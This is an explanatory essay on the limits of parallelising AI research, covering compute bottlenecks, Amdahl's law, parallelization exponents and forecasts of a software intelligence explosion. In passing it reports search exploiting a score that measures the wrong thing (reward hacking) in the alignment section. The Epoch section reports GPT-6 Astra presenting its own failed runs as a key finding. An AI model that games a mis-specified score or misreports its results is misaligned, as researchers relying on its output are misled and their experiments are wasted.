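Experiments that don't depend on each other may still be unable to run at the same time if there aren't enough processors. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 processors for research and a typical experiment uses eight of them for a day. The laboratory can run 125 experiments a day, so if its agents propose 10,000, running them all will take 80 days. Adding more agents would only lengthen the queue, because they would propose more experiments without adding processors.

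In interviews, Forethought asked researchers to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee, each thinking 30 times as fast, for 900 times as much mental work. There would be enough extra computing power to run the copies, but computing power for experiments would grow only as usual. The researchers guessed that AI progress would become between 2 and 20 times as fast. Most thought computing time would be the main limit on faster progress, and one said there was already a backlog of experiments.

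These were rough guesses by five people whom Forethought found through its interviewers' own contacts. Forethought considers their views most typical of researchers who already expect fast progress. The five were also imagining copies of human employees rather than today's agents.

When computers are scarce, extra thinking is useful mainly for choosing experiments. If 1 idea in 100 works, the laboratory with 125 experiments a day gets 1.25 successes a day. Doubling the share of good ideas would add as many successes as another 1,000 processors. The copies could also catch subtle mistakes before an experiment started and stop it early if the result was clear.

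The researchers disagreed about how much it would help to choose experiments better. One suspected that a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, so better choices could bring large gains. Another thought that people already choose experiments well, and that noise in the results limits further improvement.

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labor includes work done by AI. Ten times as much labor gives about 3.5 times as much progress if research compute stays the same, and ten times as much if compute also grows tenfold. The formula leaves out the order in which experiments have to run, so it accounts for competition for compute but not for time spent waiting for earlier results.

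### What did METR find at Anthropic?

Anthropic gave METR staff access to internal data for eleven weeks in 2026 so they could estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025.

The estimate is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

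Tadepalli objects that experiments also need computing power. A company whose researchers became twice as productive would have a strong reason to double the computing power for their experiments. In Greenblatt's model, AI would then account for 55% of the combined effect and the extra computing power for 45%. Since 55% of METR's 80% is 44%, AI would account for less than half of the acceleration. This assumes that Anthropic could easily expand its research computing. If extra computing power were scarce or became much more expensive, AI would account for a larger share.

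METR's findings don't show which activities have become faster. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR published no figures for separate stages of model training. It also reports METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers saw "signs of life".

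Lorica says METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is evidence that neither a shortage of computers nor the wait for large runs will soon stop the acceleration. But Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached its conclusion.

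### Can models choose what to do next?

Well-specified tasks are only part of research. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports on a test of six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. Staff graded the results by the standard they expect of employees, and none of the models met it, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores.

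*The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that an earlier round of the test gave models 11 tasks. One mistake from that round shows why interpreting results is hard to automate. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. No program had flagged an error, because the experiment had run and produced numbers. A laboratory that based its next hundred experiments on that finding could have wasted all of them.

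Hong and colleagues also found that models could suggest promising directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the graders' criteria on average, possibly the easier ones. The models generally did better on clearly defined jobs, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones that involve judgment.

METR found a similar gap in its own tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) included tasks that require judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of these tests useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

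These results, like those of the TASTE test, show that the models have weak judgment, but not that judgment can't be split. Ten agents, or ten people, could interpret the same experiment separately and compare their conclusions, which might well have caught the mistake with the tokens. The stronger reason to call choosing a direction sustained work is that nobody learns whether the choice was right until months of later work have succeeded or failed. Better models may make better choices, but they would still have to wait for those results or find a quicker way to get them.

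### Do alignment researchers "stack"?

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares suspects that solving alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, needs a lot of serial time because the researchers who matter most do not "stack". By this he means that a team four times as large would not finish in about a quarter of the time.

In Soares's experience, each new researcher with the vision to lead sets off in a new direction. Eliezer Yudkowsky's research does not speed up Paul Christiano's, and adding a third or fourth such person speeds up neither. Assistants and like-minded colleagues might make one leader about twice as fast. Soares says he has tried several ways of getting leading researchers to work in the same direction, without success.

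He offers a deliberately crude model in which every research path would succeed, but only after 30 years of study. A hundred researchers on a hundred paths would take as long as one. He adds that real paths differ in length, so more people should help a little. For example, if the lengths are spread evenly between 20 and 40 years, then on average one researcher takes 30 years, the first of four to finish takes 24, the first of nine takes 22, and the first of 99 takes 20.2.

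Soares also suspects that the first generation may not be able to see the right approach, and that it may become visible only to people who grew up with the partial successes and failures of earlier attempts. One reader who agreed with him estimated that demanding new fields need 30 to 40 years to mature, because serious criticism of the founders usually comes from a younger generation. Another reader asked whether anyone had estimated what share of the work is serial. Soares's argument depends on that share, and he supports the argument with experience and historical analogies rather than a measurement.

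The argument also depends on how people differ. Soares thinks researchers fail to combine their efforts because good intuitions about alignment are rare and each person's intuitions lead in a different direction. Copies of one AI researcher would share the same intuitions, so they might find it much easier to work on a single research program, but they would also be more likely to miss the same flaw in it. And if the 30 years consist mostly of thinking, a faster mind would shorten them in a way that additional people can't.

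Empirical safety work can be split into independent parallel attempts. For example, the ten kinds of bad behavior that Anthropic's agents reduced in small models were separate problems, and benchmarks could score every attempt. Searching for new kinds of bad behavior should also split well, for the same reasons as bug hunting.

Soares could accept all of this, since he explicitly sets aside incremental work that has little chance of changing the overall situation. His disagreement with people who favor empirical work is therefore mostly about whether the failures that benchmarks can measure together make up the central problem. If they do, much of alignment research can use as many agents as there are computers to run them. If nobody can yet state the central problem precisely, attempts to solve it can't be scored. The agents that learned from a weak teacher also showed how readily a search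 exploits a score that measures the wrong thing.

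## What does the mix imply for a very large population of AI researchers?

If AI models learn to do all of a laboratory's research, the laboratory could have millions of researchers. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. They count 500,000 tokens as a researcher's working day, because agents on RE-Bench wrote that many on average in runs of up to eight hours. OpenAI would then have the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or plausibly 2 million to 200 million, if expert-level models cost about as much to run as today's.

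Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967, shows how little such a number can mean for one project. If a share s of the time can't be split and the rest splits perfectly, N workers are

1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

times as fast as one. Suppose a project would take one researcher 100 weeks, and 20 of those weeks consist of steps that must happen in order. Twenty million researchers could in principle do the other 80 weeks of work in a few seconds, but the project would still take 20 weeks. However many copies join, it can never go more than five times as fast. Reducing the 20 weeks to 10 would double that limit, whereas another 20 million researchers would make no noticeable difference.

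### An exponent for teamwork

Economists usually describe the same problem by counting N researchers as N^λ, where λ, the parallelization penalty, is normally between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.4, fifty times as many researchers count as 50^0.4, or about 4.8, times as many.

The table compares this rule with Amdahl's law.

| Researchers | Times as fast if a fifth can't be split | Times as fast with λ = 0.4 |
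|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| 50 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 15.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.0 | 251 |

The two rules give nearly the same result for fifty researchers but differ by a factor of 50 for a million, so we can't use experience with ordinary teams to decide which rule to use for enormous teams.

The evidence for any particular λ is also poor. In the comments on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a 2025 post by Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland, one writer uses 0.4, which they describe as about the harshest penalty they have heard of and think came from studies of software engineering. Davidson and Houlden (2025) use 0.6 in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* but say they know of no good evidence. Economists' estimates for research in general average only about 0.2 and vary widely.

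Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI fitted a standard growth model to three subfields of AI research, using the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort. Chan and colleagues averaged Ho and Whitfill's central estimates and got an exponent on research effort of λ = 1.40. Taken literally, this means that multiplying the number of researchers by 50 would multiply their effective research input by about 240. Ho and Whitfill regard exponents above 1 as unrealistic.

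λ is hard to estimate on its own because the model has a second exponent, β, for how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better. If research effort and software quality both grow steadily, the data determine only the ratio r = λ/β. For example, if software quality doubles 1.4 times for every doubling of researchers, λ = 1.4 with β = 1 fits as well as λ = 0.7 with β = 0.5.

Even a well-measured λ would be an average over activities that differ widely in how well they can be split. In the Amdahl example, the speedup from one researcher to two corresponds to an exponent of 0.74, while the speedup from 50 to 100 corresponds to an exponent of 0.05. Someone who measured the first doubling and assumed a constant exponent would expect 50 researchers to be 18 times as fast as one, instead of 4.6 times. As a laboratory grows, its hyperparameter sweeps soon take almost no time,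 and most of the remaining time goes to training runs and deciding what to try next. If Soares is right that leading alignment researchers don't "stack", λ for their kind of work may be close to zero.

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, uses three quantities instead of a single exponent: the share of research tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. These would be more informative, but someone has to measure them separately for each field.

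### A ceiling that can rise

Trammell objects that N^λ has no upper limit, so under that formula enough researchers could make technology improve at any speed. But a robot factory's productivity won't double in the next ten minutes however many engineers join it, because they have to find, build and test each improvement, probably over several rounds.

Trammell's model, which *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* (2026) sets out in full, adds parallelization technology, meaning whatever helps researchers divide their work, coordinate it and combine the results. Trammell's example is Anthropic's software for teams of agents, and the shared graph behind the Fermat proof would also count. The amount of effective research depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or this technology.

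One simple function that behaves this way is 1/(1/R + 1/P), where R is the research input and P is the parallelization technology. If P is 100, an R of 100 gives 50 units of effective research, an R of 1,000 gives 91, and no R gives more than 100. With P fixed, this is much like Amdahl's law. Trammell's addition is that P can grow. What happens after AI takes over research depends on how fast it does:

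- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research input grows, it never becomes the scarce input, and the standard model's forecasts stand.
- If it improves more slowly than that, but faster than the technological frontier, progress still explodes, only more slowly.
- If it improves just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but progress doesn't keep accelerating.

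Trammell thinks a lack of researchers has usually held back technology more than a lack of ways to use them. That could change if the number of AI researchers grows much faster than any human workforce has.

No laboratory could have enough chips to make AI research perfectly parallel by testing every possible model at once and keeping the best. Trammell calculates that even if each parameter of a 10-trillion-parameter model were only 0 or 1, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models, and storing them all with today's technology would require a cube more than 10^(1 trillion) kilometers wide.

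Real research needs far fewer trials because researchers learn from earlier ones, but they have to wait for those results and coordinate with each other. Trammell expects AI researchers to be much easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and read each other's experiment logs at once. This might raise the ceiling a lot in a single jump, but it wouldn't remove it.

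It seems hard to dispute that a ceiling exists, but nobody knows where it is. Ho and Whitfill point out that Trammell's version is even harder to estimate than the standard model. In the pandoc experiment, the slower gains beyond 128 agents could mean that system was near its ceiling. Trammell has proposed using NanoGPT to test for a ceiling in AI research.

### The case for a large speed-up

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that even with a fixed stock of computers, better AI would provide more and better researchers, who would improve AI further, and that this feedback could outweigh diminishing returns.

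Davidson and Houlden try to estimate how large the effect would be. They use the scenario from Forethought's interviews, with 30 copies of each researcher thinking 30 times as fast. One of their estimates treats the copies and the speed separately. It assumes that progress grows with the square root of labor, because computing power matters equally, and that λ = 0.6 applies to the copies:

- Thirty times as many researchers make progress 30^(0.5 × 0.6) = 2.8 times as fast.
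- Thinking 30 times as fast makes it 30^0.5 = 5.5 times as fast.
- Together, they make it about 15 times as fast.

The formula would give a speed-up of 7.7 if the same 900-fold increase in thinking came entirely from extra copies at human speed, and 30 if it came entirely from faster thinking. The case for a large effect therefore depends more on thinking speed than on the number of researchers.

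After considering several other methods, Davidson and Houlden settle on an initial speed-up in software progress of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. They then simulate what happens as AI keeps improving itself. They estimate about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress in a single year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

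Progress accelerates only if r is above 1, and for a given r, a larger parallelization penalty (a smaller λ) makes the acceleration slower. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, which uses the doubtful λ of 1.40, software quality takes 4.5 months to double at first, and each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Progress becomes ten times as fast as today after about 17 months. The table repeats the calculation with smaller values of λ and the same r of about 1.4.

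| λ | Doublings until progress is ten times as fast | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 8.5 | 17 months |
| 0.6 | 20 | 3 years |
| 0.4 | 30 | 4.5 years |
| 0.2 | 60 | 9 years |

Sixty doublings would be an improvement by a factor of about 10^18. Davidson and Houlden guess that software can improve by a factor of 10^6 to 10^16 after full automation, so with the smallest λ, software would probably reach its limits before progress became ten times as fast.

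A shortage of computers could also stop the feedback. Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing accounts for about two thirds of the effect of research inputs at AI companies. If so, and if computing power stays fixed, the relevant r falls from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6, and progress slows over time. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* describes a stricter formula, under which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress only about 30 times as fast.

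In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to settle whether researchers can replace computing power, using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. According to Ho and Whitfill, the answer depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. If they don't, researchers can largely replace computing power, but otherwise extra researchers are of little use without more computing power.

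Forecasts from late 2026 differ just as much. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that naively extrapolating the acceleration at Anthropic leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, partly because of its progress on verifiable problems. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) doubts that large numbers of agents working in parallel will bring dramatic gains. The results behind the first two forecasts come mostly from well-specified or easily checked work, which also splits best into parallel attempts.

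### A company with one week

Greenblatt and Lifland imagine three AI companies that each use the same total amount of computing, measured in H100s, a type of Nvidia processor.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | Median at a leading company | Like a leading company after rapid hiring | Like the world's 100 best |
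| H100s | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp stands for a company whose 200,000 AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so that they experience 50 years in one.

Most people would expect SlowCorp to achieve far less in its week than NormalCorp does in its year. Greenblatt and Lifland guess at least ten times less. AutomatedCorp's advantage over NormalCorp is similar to NormalCorp's over SlowCorp, so they argue that AutomatedCorp should also make at least ten times as much progress as NormalCorp, and their best guess is 20 times. Anyone who expects a small gain from automation has to explain why reducing the number and speed of researchers would affect progress so much more than increasing them.

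They allow for worse returns to extra researchers at larger scales. The step up from SlowCorp multiplies the workforce by 5, and the step to AutomatedCorp multiplies it by 50. Their allowance is roughly like using a λ of 0.7 for the first step and 0.3 for the second, so each step is worth about a factor of three.

One commenter replies that AI development has adapted to its present mix of people and computers. SlowCorp would have 625,000 processors per researcher and no established way to use them, but a field that had always worked under those conditions would have automated its sweeps and made its training runs far more parallel. SlowCorp would still be slower than NormalCorp, but perhaps by less than it first seems. This weakens the comparison, because some of SlowCorp's disadvantage comes from the sudden change, and AutomatedCorp has 50 years to adapt.

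Another commenter prefers the estimate of 10 to the estimate of 20, objecting that a thousand research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times each, and that managing them and combining their results would get harder as the number of groups grew. The research ideas that Si, Yang and Hashimoto collected from one model were about as repetitive. Someone replies that the penalty might be harsh, but that the copies are also more capable and 50 times as fast. Even with λ = 0.4, the extra workers are equivalent to making everyone about five times as fast, on top of the 50-fold speedup that the scenario already assumes. Greenblatt and Lifland also assume that somebody has solved the problem of copies thinking too much alike, which may be the hardest part.

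A third commenter suggests that people disagree because they picture different graphs of which tasks depend on which. Those who picture a deep, narrow graph think extra workers hardly help, while those who picture a wide one think enough computing power can get around any slow task. For example, suppose a project has 10,000 one-day tasks. If the longest chain of dependent tasks has 1,000 tasks, then 50 workers are at most 10 times as fast as one. If it has only 10, they are at least 47 times as fast.

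The commenter proposes building simple models of how research improvements depend on one another. The person replying is skeptical and recommends looking at how parallel AI research is now and at what economists usually find. But today's laboratories have thousands of researchers, not millions, so their experience can't show where a limit on parallel research lies if it is above that scale. An accurate dependency graph could, but nobody knows what it looks like. Records of which past improvements depended on which would be a better start than invented graphs.

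### Three ways to shorten the chain

A laboratory can also try to reduce the sustained work itself by running its AI researchers faster, having them follow several branches at once, or using models that need fewer steps.

**Faster thinking** shortens every step of thought, as Bostrom's speed superintelligence would. In Greenblatt and Lifland's scenario, a researcher running at 50 times human speed needs about 10 H100s, and one at human speed needs a fifth of an H100. The same computers can run 200,000 fast researchers or 10 million slow ones. With λ = 0.4, the fast group gets about ten times as much done.

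These figures ignore that running a model slowly is more efficient. But with this λ, the fast researchers would still come out ahead unless speed made each thought take about 350 times as much computing power. A laboratory that believes in a harsh parallelization penalty should use its computing power to make researchers faster before adding more of them, if its hardware allows it. Greenblatt guesses that a millionfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better software, would allow a thousand times as many copies but make each only four times as fast. If that is right, ordinary progress would mostly add researchers rather than speed them up.

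Faster thinking doesn't shorten experiments, so if a research cycle takes a week of thought and a week of training, thinking 50 times as fast only cuts it from two weeks to just over one. To shorten the cycle further, the laboratory has to make training faster too. Davidson and Houlden model this by assuming that training runs must take half as long each time software progress doubles in speed. They roughly estimate that software then has to double six times, instead of five, before progress becomes twice as fast. The extra doubling hardly changes their forecasts, but the model assumes that developers can keep using better software to shorten training runs.

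Researchers can follow several branches at once by working ahead on every possible answer to the current question. OpenAI's agents did this in a small way when separate groups tried to prove and to disprove the Navier–Stokes conjecture. But if each stage has three possible answers, the number of researchers needed roughly triples with each added stage, so a million researchers can cover only 13 stages at once and a billion only 19.

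Almost all of this work is wasted. With 13 stages, about 800,000 researchers work on the branches, and the project uses the results of only 13 of them. If each branch also needs an experiment, the laboratory will run out of processors long before it runs out of researchers. The method is most useful for working one or two stages ahead, when there are few possible answers and the experiments need little computing.

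A stronger model may find immediately what a weaker one would find only after several failures, or it may complete the whole chain of steps in one attempt. The best evidence is the long proofs that models have completed in single attempts. Chan and colleagues also cite METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI can complete, which has doubled about every three months since 2024. If that trend continues, AI would be able to complete projects of several months by mid-2028.

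This is only indirect evidence that chains get shorter. METR measures how long the tasks take people, and a model could finish a long task by going through the same steps more quickly and reliably. In the NanoGPT contest, even Claude Fable 5 needed more than a week of successive experiments. When a model can't predict an experiment's outcome, it still has to run the experiment.

A better model also takes time to build. Chan and colleagues report that the largest training runs can last three months or more. A company that waits for each new model before continuing its research adds that time to the chain. It can avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving a model it has already trained, or by finding methods that reach the same ability with less training. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.
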